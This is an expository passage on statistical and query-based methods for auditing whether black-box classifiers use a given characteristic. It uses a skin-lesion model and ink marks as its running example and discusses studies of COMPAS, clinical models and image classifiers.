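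A monitor can score the right characteristics and still adjust for them badly if its scores contain random errors. Suppose it scores ink perfectly but scores rulers with the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 used in an earlier section. Adjusting for the ruler score then lowers Model C's coefficient for ink only from 1.13 to 0.63, instead of to zero, so part of the false ink gap remains.

A regression that assumes the wrong shape for one characteristic's effect can also misestimate the effect of another. ProPublica's regression found that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores even after adjustment for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. Any part of age's effect that a straight line misses acts like an omitted variable, and if the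 racial groups differ in age, the coefficient for race absorbs some of it.

To find how the COMPAS score depends on age, researchers looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that at most ages at least one defendant has nothing else that raises the score, so the lowest score reflects age alone. It falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 points a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 points a year after that, although the company's documentation describes a straight line. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, though only the company could confirm their assumptions.

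### When two characteristics nearly always appear together

Regression can separate ink from rulers only because some lesions have one without the other. In the table, 200 of the 800 benign lesions do. If rulers instead appeared next to 156 of the 160 marked lesions and 16 of the 640 unmarked ones, only 20 of the 800 would have one without the other.

The standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Here $\rho$ is about 0.92 and the factor is 2.6. With 800 lesions, the monitor can estimate the coefficient for ink about as precisely as it could with 116 lesions if ink and rulers were unrelated. Both coefficients could fail to reach statistical significance even if the two scores together clearly predicted *p*. The monitor can still test them jointly and report that the model responds to ink, rulers or both.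 If ink and rulers always appeared together, the monitor could not conclude anything more specific from the records.

Flexible curves make the problem worse, because a curve in one score can closely match a curve in another. For models that add two effects of any shape, Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the average squared error in either estimated effect can be up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the average squared error of the model's fitted values, where $\rho$ is the highest correlation that any function of one input can have with any function of the other. The error of the fitted values excludes random noise in the outcome.

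Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that $\rho$ equals 1 for anything visible in the image. A model that receives both the whole photograph and a separate ink score can attribute the effect of ink to either one. A monitor should therefore adjust for other named characteristics, such as rulers and lesion size, rather than for everything in the picture.

### Mimic models

A mimic model can replace the straight lines of a regression with curves learned from the data. Tan and colleagues use a type that adds up one curve for each input and, optionally, one surface for each pair of inputs:

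$$\hat S = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Anyone can plot $h_i$ and see how the predicted score changes with, say, age. Their method, Distill-and-Compare, has three steps:

1. Train the mimic model to reproduce the black box's scores from every input in the file, including any that the operator says it does not use.
2. Train an *outcome model* of the same type, on the same cases and inputs, to predict what actually happened.
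3. Subtract the outcome model's curves from the mimic's. Where the difference is positive, the black box assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

They refit both models on many subsets of the data to get a margin of error for each difference. They applied the method to four scores:

| Score | What it predicts | Main finding | Mimic's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether a stopped person has a weapon | The mimic recovered the known formula | 0.0 on a scale of 0–5 |
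| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | The score used only the inputs the police had named | 17 on a scale of 0–500 |
| Lending Club | Loan default | The score responded weakly to the housing crisis | 2.6 on a scale of 2–36 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | The score differed from outcomes on race, sex and some ages | 2.0 on a scale of 1–10 |

The Stop-and-Frisk score was a check on the method because researchers had published its formula. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 police stops with 40 inputs, the mimic recovered these three point values and assigned zero to the other inputs.

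In Chicago, the score ignores eight inputs, but the outcome model gave weight to some of them, including race and sex. Those inputs therefore carried information about shootings that the police could have used but did not.

The Lending Club finding depends on two inputs. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later loans. The company's score showed the same pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly.

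For COMPAS, prior offences had very similar effects in the two models. But the mimic assigned more risk than the outcomes justified to Black defendants and to women, and less to White defendants and to men. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic's risk was low, while the outcome model's was at its highest. Some of these groups are small, as 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues also warn that past discrimination may have affected the recorded outcomes.

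### Inputs missing from the file

A mimic can mislead if the black box used inputs that the file lacks. Tan and colleagues test for this by comparing the mimic's errors with the outcome model's. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make large errors on the same cases. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

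The test cannot detect an input that affects the score but does not help predict the outcome, which may be the kind of input an auditor is looking for. It can also give a positive result when no input is missing. Outcomes are hardest to predict for people at medium risk, and if their scores are also harder to reproduce, the errors will be correlated.

Other evidence still suggests that the COMPAS file is incomplete. A straight-line model, the curves and a random forest (a more complex type of model) all had an error of about 2 points. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, that would leave about half of their variance unexplained. Adding 3,000 more defendants to the mimic's training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Neither the shape of the model nor the amount of data seems to be the main problem.

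COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. Even after Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's data, they lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, but they don't trust its curves. For example, if age is correlated with the missing answers, the curve for age will partly reflect those answers.

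The omitted-variable formula supports their objection, and it applies to race as well. Comparing the mimic with the outcome model does not solve the problem, because the biases in the two models cancel only if the missing answers affect the score and the outcome equally. The mimic shows that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than White defendants with the same recorded inputs, but not that COMPAS used race.

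### The bilirubin study

A mimic can be very informative when the file contains the inputs that matter. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied a neural network that rates liver failure in intensive care from 0 to 4. Doctors define this rating by the bilirubin level in the blood, with up to 1.2 mg/dl counting as 0 and anything above 11.9 mg/dl counting as 4. The network received 43 measurements, including bilirubin, and was right 97% of the time.

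The researchers looked for the simplest readable model that best fit the network's predictions, and found that a single curve for bilirubin explained 99% of the variation in them. They then added four other measurements that were strongly correlated with the predictions, such as urine output, but the curves for all four were flat. When they left bilirubin out, these curves were no longer flat, but the model explained only 40% of the variation.

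The network had learned the definition of the rating and little else. When Hagmann and colleagues replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a rating of 0 in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the share of cases whose true rating was 0. The network would be useless for a patient without a bilirubin test. A monitor can fit the two readable models using only the inputs and predictions, but needs query access to test the network with the bilirubin values replaced.

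They also ran the procedure directly on sepsis diagnoses, without a neural network. By definition, these diagnoses require both a suspected infection and an organ-failure score of at least 2. The procedure picked out infection but gave the organ-failure score a flat curve, because the score almost never changed the diagnosis. Only 522 of the 28,122 records with a suspected infection had a score below 2. A flat curve therefore shows that a characteristic adds little in these records, but the model might still respond to it in other patients.

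### How closely a mimic has to fit

Readable models can closely match the predictions of complex ones when all the inputs are available. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on 25 facts about stroke patients and made 24 more by adding a deliberate flaw to copies. A readable model with 42 terms explained 95.9% of the variance in the models' log-odds on average, and 92.5% for the neural networks alone. A monitor with logged outputs for enough patients could fit a model like this.

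GPT-6 Astra, which could query the models, wrote readable versions of them that explained 97.6%, though these typically had 128 terms, which is a lot to read. It also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, but 60% of the checkable problems it reported failed Liu and Yang's check. Most of those that failed were real features of the models that were too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not there. A monitor should therefore check anything surprising in a mimic against the black box's own predictions.

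A good average fit may not be enough to compare groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trains a language model to mimic a hate-speech classifier. The disparity between groups estimated from the mimic matched the classifier's only after about 500 to 750 queried examples.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes between matching a model's outputs and matching how those outputs change when someone changes the input. The distinction matters most when characteristics nearly coincide. If all but 20 of the benign lesions have either both ink and a ruler or neither, a mimic that relies on ink when Model C relies on the ruler will still predict Model C's outputs correctly for the other 780, but it will mispredict how the output changes when someone removes the ruler.

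### Replacing a characteristic with an independent draw

Coefficients for different characteristics can be hard to compare because their units differ. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) instead measures how much worse predictions of a decision become when noise replaces one characteristic. The method is for decision-makers that nobody can query, including people.

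Let *Y* be the decision, $X_1$ the characteristic of interest and $X_2$ all the others. The auditor first estimates $f(X_1, X_2)$, the average decision for each combination. It then replaces each case's $X_1$ with the value from another case chosen at random, $X_1'$, and compares the prediction errors:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X_1', X_2))^2\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X_1, X_2))^2\big]$$

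The reliance on $X_1$ is *r*, and *b* is the error that remains with the real values. If *f* is correct, *r* is at least *b*. For Model C's predictions on the benign lesions in the table, *r* − *b* is 0.018 for rulers and 0 for ink. For Model B, the difference is 0 for rulers and 0.003 for ink.

Vebman proves that *r* equals *b* exactly when the average decision does not vary with $X_1$ among cases with the same $X_2$. For yes-or-no decisions, this is a fairness criterion called *conditional statistical parity*. In lending, it requires equal approval rates for racial groups among applicants with the same income and debts, if those are the factors considered legitimate. This criterion resembles the test in the previous section, but it holds chosen characteristics fixed instead of the outcome, and compares only averages.

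Reliance also depends on how common a characteristic is. If only 2.5% of benign lesions had ink, Model B's reliance on ink would fall from 0.003 to 0.0005, even though ink would affect the prediction for each marked lesion just as much. In one of Vebman's invented examples, an admissions officer subtracts 2 points for one racial group and adds 1 point for one sex, but relies more on sex than on race.

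Vebman applied the measure to how often 21 US Supreme Court justices interrupt the lawyers arguing before them. Eleven justices relied most on the lawyer's gender, seven on whether they went on to vote for the lawyer's side, and three on the lawyer's experience. But the effects of gender were mostly small. For 12 of the justices, the lawyer being a woman changed the rate by less than one interruption per 1,000 words, compared with an overall average of 10.7.

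Some estimates of *r* − *b* were negative, which would be impossible if *f* were correct. Vebman attributes this to errors in the estimated *f*, which came from a straight-line regression. A poor fit can therefore distort this measure, as it can a mimic model.

The method also needs cases with every combination that the random draws can produce. If every ink-marked lesion also had a ruler, the records would contain no predictions for ink alone. If only four marked lesions lacked a ruler, the estimate would depend heavily on those four. One can instead draw $X_1'$ only from cases with the same $X_2$, which avoids impossible combinations. But if ink and rulers nearly always appear together, the draw will nearly always return the original value, and the model will seem to rely on neither.

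### Measuring one concept at a time

Some measures avoid fitting a model altogether. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024), the model's answer *h* and the characteristic *c* are each +1 for yes and −1 for no, although *c* can also take values in between. The paper starts from three axioms:

- **Linearity:** the total is the sum of a separate contribution from each case.
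- **Recursivity:** splitting a case into two with the same *h* and *c*, and the same total probability, changes nothing.
- **Similarity:** a case contributes more when *h* and *c* are closer.

Feng and colleagues propose three measures, each an average of some similarity between *h* and *c*. The symmetric measure is the average of *h* × *c*. The class-conditioned measure is the average of *c* among cases where the model predicts yes, which they interpret as how necessary the characteristic is. The concept-conditioned measure is the average of *h* among cases with the characteristic, which they interpret as how sufficient it is.

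The symmetric, class-conditioned and concept-conditioned measures do not adjust for other characteristics. In the earlier example of a clinic that refers every lesion with a *p* above 0.50, Models A and B refer the same 200 melanomas. Both models have a symmetric measure of 0.52, a class-conditioned measure of 0.20 and a concept-conditioned measure of −0.14, although only Model B responds to ink.

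The symmetric measure is also hard to interpret for rare characteristics, because it counts shared absences as similarity. If ink appeared on a random 2.5% of lesions, unrelated to the referrals, the measure would be 0.57, higher than in the example.

Feng and colleagues deliberately leave out the true outcome, arguing that whether a loan was repaid does not matter for how an applicant's profession affects the model. That is true of the effect itself, but an auditor may still need the outcome to isolate it. Their experiments partly address this by also calculating each measure with the true labels. They compared two image classifiers that were both 87% accurate. The images that one labelled as cats more often showed a tail, torso or legs, while those that the other labelled as cats more often showed an eye. This is a real difference between the classifiers, but the measure does not show whether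 either used the tail or something that tends to appear with it.

### Testing concepts by betting

Teneggi and Sulam do adjust for other concepts. They test three null hypotheses about a classifier's output:

- **Global:** the output is independent of the concept across all images.
- **Global conditional:** the output is independent of the concept among images with the same values of all the other concepts.
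- **Local conditional:** for one particular image, fixing the concept at its observed value, in addition to some of the others, does not change the distribution of outputs.

A classifier's output for "dog" might depend on "stick" across all images, for instance, but not once "tail" and "paws" are fixed.

Each test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. For the global conditional test of ink, the monitor starts with $1 and takes one lesion at a time. It makes a fake ink score by drawing at random from the scores that are plausible given the lesion's other characteristics. It then bets that the real score fits the prediction better than the fake one, judging by the pattern in earlier lesions. Its wealth after lesion *t* is

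$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the share of its wealth that it bets and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the real and fake scores are interchangeable and the average payoff is zero. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, so the monitor can reject the null hypothesis when it does. This guarantee also makes betting useful for continuous monitoring.

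The tests rank concepts by how quickly the bets succeed. Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold for rejection when they test many concepts. With 20 concepts, the first rejection requires $400, the second $200, and so on. This keeps the expected share of discoveries that are false at or below 5%.

The tests were checked on a network that counts coloured digits in images, where the relations between digits had been built in deliberately. The global conditional test kept false alarms at the intended rate, but it needed a suitable similarity function, and with a linear one it almost never detected anything. With only 100 images, it also wrongly ranked blue twos, which had no relation to the digit in question, above green fives, which did.

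An evaluation on photographs of ten animal species covered 20 concepts per species, half of which belonged to the animal. Comparing each method's ten top-ranked concepts with the ten that belonged gave an F1 score of 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the global conditional test and 0.53 for the weights of a simple linear model built on the concepts. This grading assumes that classifiers use the animals' own attributes, so an accurate test would score poorly on a classifier that relied on the background.

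A monitor with logged outputs can run both global tests, because they need only *p* and the scores. The local test requires running part of the classifier on new internal representations, which an outside monitor cannot do.

The conditional tests also need a good way to generate the fake scores. If the fake ink scores do not reflect how closely ink goes with rulers, Model C may fail the test for ink. Near-collinearity is a problem even with perfect fakes. In the benign lesions in the table, a fake ink score would differ from the real one for about 26% of lesions. If only 20 lesions had ink without a ruler or a ruler without ink, that share would fall to about 5%. The monitor would neither win nor lose money on the other 95%, so it might run out of lesions before it reached $20.

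## When an association does not mean the model uses the characteristic

In the previous section, Model C responded to rulers, and a monitor could discover this by scoring rulers as well as ink. From here on, Model C responds to lesion size instead. It still ignores ink, and the monitor does not score size.

Suppose surgeons draw more often on large lesions. In both diagnosis groups, 75% of the marked lesions and 25% of the unmarked ones are large. Model C predicts 0.835 for large melanomas and 0.535 for small ones, and 0.23 for large benign lesions and 0.03 for small ones. Its average for the marked melanomas is therefore

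$$0.75 \times 0.835 + 0.25 \times 0.535 = 0.76,$$

the same as Model B's. The other three averages match too:

| Lesions | Number | Of which large | Model B: mean *p* | Model C: mean *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, pen mark visible | 120 | 90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Melanoma, no pen mark | 80 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Benign, pen mark visible | 160 | 120 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Benign, no pen mark | 640 | 160 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

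Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis gives a gap of 0.15 for melanomas and 0.10 for benign lesions, whichever model the operator runs. Attributing this gap to the ink relies on the assumption that only the diagnosis affects both the ink and the prediction, but here size also affects both.

Comparing more than the averages may not help. Suppose Model B's predictions also depend on how dark a lesion is, and darkness is unrelated to ink. The model predicts 0.835 for the darkest 75% of marked melanomas and the darkest 25% of unmarked ones, and 0.535 for the other melanomas. It applies the same rule to benign lesions, predicting 0.23 and 0.03. This model uses ink, since a moderately dark lesion gets the higher prediction only if it has a mark. But every combination of *p*, *s* and *y* would occur exactly as often as under Model C, so no test on those three columns could distinguish the models.

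### Why more records don't help

Some marked lesions are small and some unmarked ones are large, so the monitor could still distinguish the models by scoring size and adjusting for it, as it could with rulers.

Now suppose that every marked lesion were large and every unmarked one small. Let $s_i$ be 1 if lesion *i* has a mark, $r_i$ be 1 if it is large, and $x_i$ be everything else about it. Then $s_i = r_i$ in every row, so for any function *h*,

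$$h(s_i, x_i) = h(r_i, x_i).$$

A model that uses ink and a model that uses size in the same way would produce identical records. Their predictions would differ for a small lesion with an ink mark, but the file would not contain one, even with a million more lesions from the same clinic.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give a simple numerical example in *Null importance*. Two input columns always hold the same number. One model outputs the second column and another outputs the average of the two, so their outputs agree on every record. If someone enters 2 in the first column and 0 in the second, the first model outputs 0 and the averaging model outputs 1. Only the averaging model uses the first column, and only an input that never occurs in the records can show this.

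They also give conditions under which a statistical test can show whether the model uses the characteristic. Roughly, the file must contain everything that determines the output, and the characteristic must still vary when everything else in the file stays the same. A lender's file might come close to meeting both conditions, but a photograph can't meet the second, because fixing every pixel also fixes the ink.

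Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, make the general point with a result from causal theory, which implies that data on associations alone can't, in general, answer questions about what happens when someone changes something. Extra assumptions can sometimes make those questions answerable, but more elaborate modelling can't. A mimic model like those Tan and colleagues train has the same limit, because it learns from the same rows of data.

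### Use without an association

A comparison of averages can also miss a characteristic that the model uses. As the previous section showed, the effect of an omitted characteristic can cancel out the effect of ink, leaving no gap between the averages. A measure that compares whole distributions, such as HSIC, may still detect a difference.

Sometimes even HSIC can't detect that a model uses a characteristic. Raskutti and colleagues describe an output that is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is related to the output, but together they determine it. A skin classifier would behave this way if it predicted 0.20 for lesions that were either marked with ink or large, but not both, and 0.10 for all the others. In a clinic where half of the marked lesions and half of the unmarked ones were large, half of each group would get 0.20 and half 0.10. A regression with one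 term for ink and one for size would also miss the effect of the ink, because the coefficient for ink would be zero. The monitor would have to compare marked and unmarked lesions separately for each size.

Adjustment can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model's prediction rises with the number of colours in a photograph, and violet ink counts as a colour. Adding ink raises the prediction, so the model uses ink. But if a monitor compares only photographs with the same number of colours, marked and unmarked ones get the same predictions, because ink affects the prediction only through the number of colours.

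A small sample is the most common reason a monitor misses a gap. With 100 lesions instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, the standard errors of Model B's two gaps would be about 0.09 and 0.06, so each gap would fail to reach significance more than half the time. A monitor that finds nothing should report the largest gap its data can't rule out. For example, "no gap larger than 0.02" is more useful than "no significant gap", which doesn't limit how large the gap could be.

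### What the records can still rule out

Some patterns in the records do narrow down the explanations, even when important characteristics are missing from the file. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use a method called FCI (fast causal inference), which allows for causes that nobody measured. It starts with a diagram in which every characteristic is linked to every other and to the prediction. It removes a link whenever two quantities are independent given some of the others, and then uses the pattern of independences to work out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The researchers add one piece of knowledge, that the prediction can't have caused anything in the image. The result for each characteristic is one of four:

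| Link between characteristic and prediction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Arrow to the prediction | The characteristic affects the prediction |
| Arrows at both ends | An unmeasured cause affects both, and the characteristic does not affect the prediction |
| Circle at the characteristic, arrow at the prediction | The characteristic affects the prediction, or an unmeasured cause affects both, or both |
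| None | The two are independent given some of the other characteristics |

The researchers tested the method on a neural network trained on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The answer the network had to predict depended only on vertical bars and circles. Rectangles were more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar, so they were associated with the answer without affecting it. The network reached 81% accuracy. The researchers then deliberately left circles out of the list of characteristics given to FCI. It still classed vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions, and correctly attributed the association between rectangles and the predictions to something unmeasured.

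The horizontal bars help distinguish an effect of rectangles from a hidden cause. Among images with the same vertical bars, horizontal bars are unrelated to the prediction. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be related to it too, because they make rectangles more common. But among images with a rectangle, horizontal bars are related to the prediction, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to have come with a circle, and circles raise the prediction. This pattern fits a hidden cause and does not fit an effect of rectangles.

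With only ink, diagnosis and prediction in the file, FCI would give the ambiguous third result for both Model B and Model C. That result is not misleading, but to resolve the ambiguity, the monitor needs an extra column for something that, like the horizontal bars, affects the ink and has no other connection to the prediction.

The surgeon's identity might help distinguish Model B from Model C. Suppose two surgeons each see 400 of the 800 benign lesions, assigned at random, and the first marks 30% of their lesions with ink while the second marks 10%. Under Model B, predictions average 0.11 for the first surgeon's lesions and 0.09 for the second's, because more of the first surgeon's lesions have ink. Under Model C, both averages are 0.10, because both surgeons see the same mix of sizes. The difference under Model B is small, so the monitor would need roughly 3,000 benign lesions to detect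 it reliably. The monitor would also need to be confident that the surgeons use the same camera and see the same kinds of patients.

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two networks trained on real images, repeating the analysis on resampled data to see which links were stable. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, the possible causes found most consistently among 26 characteristics were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier, tested on only 239 chest X-rays, the most consistent were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung. These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the method works because nobody knows the true answers. FCI also assumes that effects don't cancel out exactly, as they do in the coin example, and any of its independence tests can give a wrong result.

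### Erasing the ink

Query access makes the question much easier. The monitor erases the mark from a photograph, submits both versions and compares the outputs:

| Marked lesions | Model B: before → after | Model C: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 melanomas | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| 160 benign lesions | 0.18 → 0.08 | 0.18 → 0.18 |

Each lesion is its own control, so its size, diagnosis, camera and any other unscored characteristics stay the same. If the model always gives the same output for the same image, a change in its output for one photograph is enough to show that it uses the ink in that photograph. Showing how much ink matters across the clinic's patients requires more photographs.

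Sani and colleagues describe an informal test of this kind on Google's image-labelling service. The service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label became "monocular". Google apologised and revised the system, but said it had no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. The test result and Google's statement are compatible, since one photograph can't show how often skin tone changes a label.

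The edit has to change only the characteristic, which is often the hardest part. Painting over ink may leave a smooth patch that the model also responds to. One check is to paint over bare skin of the same size. If that changes the prediction just as much, the ink is not the reason the prediction changed.

Changing a characteristic by degrees gives more information than removing it. Penzel and Denzler make gradual changes with an image-editing model that follows text instructions at adjustable strength. They give the example of an age classifier that may predict an older person as brown hair turns grey, but a young one again if the hair becomes fully white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown hair with white would miss this effect.

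One test of the method used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were right less than half the time on photographs with the opposite colours. Gradually darkening the fur in a photograph of a dog changed both biased networks' answers but never the ordinary network's. Yet the average size of the change in output per step was nearly the same for all three networks (0.0099 for the ordinary one and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones). The significance test also flagged background brightness for all three, although its effect was at least 16 times smaller. A monitor that reported only significance would not show that darkening the fur changed only the biased networks' answers, so it should look at the predictions themselves.

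### Hiding a concept or fixing an input

Editing thousands of photographs by hand is slow. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate it. Given a phrase such as "smiling", an image-text model finds the 50 images that match it best and the patches of each image where the concept appears. The method covers those patches, by blurring them for instance, and measures the change in the audited model's output:

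$$\text{attribution} = M(x) - M(\tilde x)$$

Here *x* is the original image and $\tilde x$ the covered one.

Tokas and colleagues checked the method by comparing its rankings of concepts with reference values, which they obtained by covering regions of each image. These regions came with the data or from a separate segmentation model. On photographs of faces, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three classifiers, compared with at most 0.32 for two earlier methods. On everyday scenes, it was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with at most 0.21. The new method is clearly better on this test, but it still often ranks concepts wrongly. The test may also favour the new method, since both rely on covering regions, and Tokas and colleagues address this concern with a further experiment.

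They then applied it to ten models that write captions for photographs of people. They ranked 79 objects by how much covering each one changed the balance of male and female words. Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning objects for nine models, and toasters were for eight. Cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning objects for seven.

Covering a region removes everything in it. If covering the mouth lowers a classifier's probability of "male", the cause may be the smile or a moustache. The method also works only for things that occupy a place in the image, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge. The method could test whether a skin classifier uses ink, but not whether it uses the lesion's size, because covering the lesion also hides its colour and border.

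For tabular data, the monitor can overwrite a column with the same value in every case and measure how much the outcomes change. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* proposes this test to check compliance with a principle in European data protection law, that a system should use no more personal information than it needs. When queries are limited, the monitor uses an algorithm to choose which columns and values to try next.

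If the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, the audit will miss any effect that doesn't move a case across the threshold. Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that have the same effect when either is present. If a model raises *p* for either ink or a ruler, removing one while the other remains would not change the output.

### Testing whether an input improves accuracy

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, turn this kind of replacement into a significance test. For each case, they compare how well the model predicts the true outcome with the real input and with a substitute, usually the average:

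$$\Delta_i = S\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - S\big(f(\tilde x_i), y_i\big)$$

The score *S* rises with accuracy. If the real value doesn't help, $\Delta_i$ should be positive in at most half of the cases, so the test counts the positive cases and compares the total with what fair coin flips would give.

For Model B, the monitor could add ink to every unmarked lesion and erase it from every marked one. The real photograph would give a better prediction than the edited one for the 120 marked melanomas and the 640 unmarked benign lesions, or 760 out of 1,000. About 526 would be enough for significance at the 5% level. Model C's predictions would not change, so its total would be zero.

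In simulations with 19 inputs, 12 of which mattered, the test detected all 12 in each of ten experiments with 500,000 test cases, for both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. With fewer cases, it was less reliable. For yes-or-no outcomes, the least important input was significant at the 5% level in all ten experiments with 100,000 cases, in five with 10,000 and in none with 1,000. The test can therefore miss a weak effect in a sample the size of the clinic's file, even with query access.

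Giesecke and colleagues also tested a model that predicts credit card default in Taiwan, using data on 7,500 customers. Recent repayment status mattered most, with a median $\Delta$ of 0.150 for the latest month. Marital status and sex were also significant, but their medians were only about 0.002, and age had a median of 0.0004. US lenders may not use these characteristics, and Giesecke and colleagues point out that a score without them might be less accurate.

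The test measures whether an input *improves* the predictions, which is not quite the same as whether the model uses it. In the credit card model, the amount a customer paid in September had a median of −0.012, about 30 times the size of the median for age. The model plainly responds to this amount, but the test classes it as insignificant because the real value usually made the prediction worse. The same could happen with ink if the monitor tested only the 280 marked lesions. The ink would help in just 120 cases, and the test would not be significant even though erasing the ink changed every prediction. Giesecke and colleagues allow for scores that ignore the outcome, and a monitor checking for use should choose one of those.

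The test's result also depends on the values given to the other inputs. One version of the test sets them all to their averages, which hides an input that acts only by multiplying another input's distance from its average, because that distance is then zero. Keeping the other inputs at their real values avoids this problem, and in the simulations the test then found all the inputs that acted only through products.

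### Are edited inputs realistic?

An operator may object that edited cases never occur in practice. If the monitor changes an applicant's age from 50 to 20 but leaves 25 years of work experience in the file, the training data probably include no such person, and the model's output may mean little. Giesecke and colleagues themselves advise against substitute values far from the training data.

This objection is stronger for some edits than for others. Clinics photograph lesions both with and without ink, so removing the ink from a photograph leaves an ordinary one. For tabular data, the monitor can restrict itself to combinations of values that occur in practice. It can also publish the edited cases, since people can look at an edited image and judge whether the edit worked, as Penzel and Denzler note.

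Realistic edits can still mislead when the monitor averages over them. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, examine the partial dependence plot, a popular tool for auditing models from outside. To draw one for age, an auditor sets everyone's age to a value *v*, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other ages:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_i)$$

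In one simulated hiring system, older applicants of one gender are more likely to get an interview, but older applicants of the other gender are less likely to. If the two effects were equally strong and the genders equally common, a plot of interview probability against age for all applicants would be flat. The auditor would see no sign of age discrimination, even though the system disadvantages younger applicants of one gender and older applicants of the other. Separate plots for each gender, or a curve for each applicant, would show the effects.

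The simulation also includes people who never apply. Only 42% of the 2,000 job seekers apply, with 23% of one gender and 63% of the other doing so. A model trained only on applicants, and any plot of that model, may not reflect how experience relates to interviews in the whole population. Hansen and Loftus conclude that any method that uses only inputs and outputs is questionable for high-stakes audits, because fairness also depends on how people came to be in the data.

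That seems right about whether hiring is fair, but it is too strong about whether the model uses a characteristic. If reducing an applicant's age by five years changes the output, the model uses age, regardless of who applied. Hansen and Loftus show that little may follow from a flat average, and that a monitor would still have to learn much more before calling the system fair.

### Does influence through a proxy count?

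A partial dependence plot can show only the effects of a model's inputs, so it can't reveal the indirect influence of race through zip code. Adler and colleagues designed their audit for this problem. They remove information about a characteristic from every column, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and measure how much its accuracy drops.

Suppose the incomes in one group are 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars, and those in another are 40, 50 and 60 thousand. The method replaces each person's income with the midpoint of the two incomes at that person's rank, so both groups end up with 30, 40 and 50 thousand. A person's group can no longer be inferred from their income, but everyone keeps their rank within their group. With more than two groups, the method uses the median instead of the midpoint.

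In a test on artificial data, three columns held the row number, twice the row number, and the negative of the row number. A decision tree used only the first and was always right. An earlier method, which replaces one column at a time with random values, gave the other two a score of 1.0, meaning no influence. When Adler and colleagues obscured the information from either of those two columns throughout the data, accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

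They also audited a decision tree that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The earlier method gave both race and sex a score of 1.0. With the new method, removing information about race left only 92% of the predictions unchanged, and removing information about sex left only 87% unchanged. These figures may understate the influence of race and sex, because the method alters one column at a time, and a combination of columns can still reveal race or sex when no single column does.

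By this measure, ink influences Model C. Large lesions are more often marked, so size carries information about ink. Removing that information would mean changing the recorded size of a quarter of the lesions, so that half of the marked lesions and half of the unmarked ones were large, and Model C's predictions for the changed lesions would be different. That does not mean Model C has a problem with ink. Size is a legitimate thing for a skin-cancer classifier to consider, and Model C would work just as well if surgeons stopped marking lesions.

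The case for counting proxies as use is much stronger in lending, because of practices like redlining. But almost everything a lender can legitimately consider, including income, carries some information about race. If every such influence counted as use, hardly any accurate model could avoid using race. Adler and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they object to simply deleting the zip code along with race, because it may also contain useful information unrelated to race.

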